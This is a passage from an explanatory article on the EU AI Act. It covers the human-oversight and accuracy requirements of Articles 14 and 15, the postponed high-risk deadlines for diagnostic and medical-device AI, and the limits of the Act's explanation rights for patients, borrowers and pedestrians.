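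Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The experiments with biased models suggest that a busy clinician with a heat map would find this hard.

Article 15 requires a system to perform with an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, but the Act doesn't set a minimum score. Together, the articles require people to understand a system well enough to use it safely. A provider could probably meet them with a black-box model if it tested the model thoroughly and supplied clear instructions.

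Most diagnostic AI is high-risk under the Act because European device law already requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to examine it before sale. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the 2026 amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, notified bodies will keep assessing diagnostic models under device law, which requires clinical evidence but has no equivalent of Article 14's detailed rules on oversight.

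The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to reduce the Act's role in medicine further by adding medical devices to a group of products to which Articles 13 to 15 don't apply directly. Vehicles have been in that group from the start. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but a carmaker answers to the vehicle approval authority.

Trading algorithms aren't on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so Articles 13 to 15 don't cover them either. Models that assess a person's creditworthiness are on the list. From December 2027, if a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of such a model, that person will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. Patients will have a similar right if a listed system, such as one used to triage emergency patients, significantly affects them. The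 Act doesn't give this right to a patient whose scan was misread by an ordinary diagnostic model or to a pedestrian hit by a driverless car.
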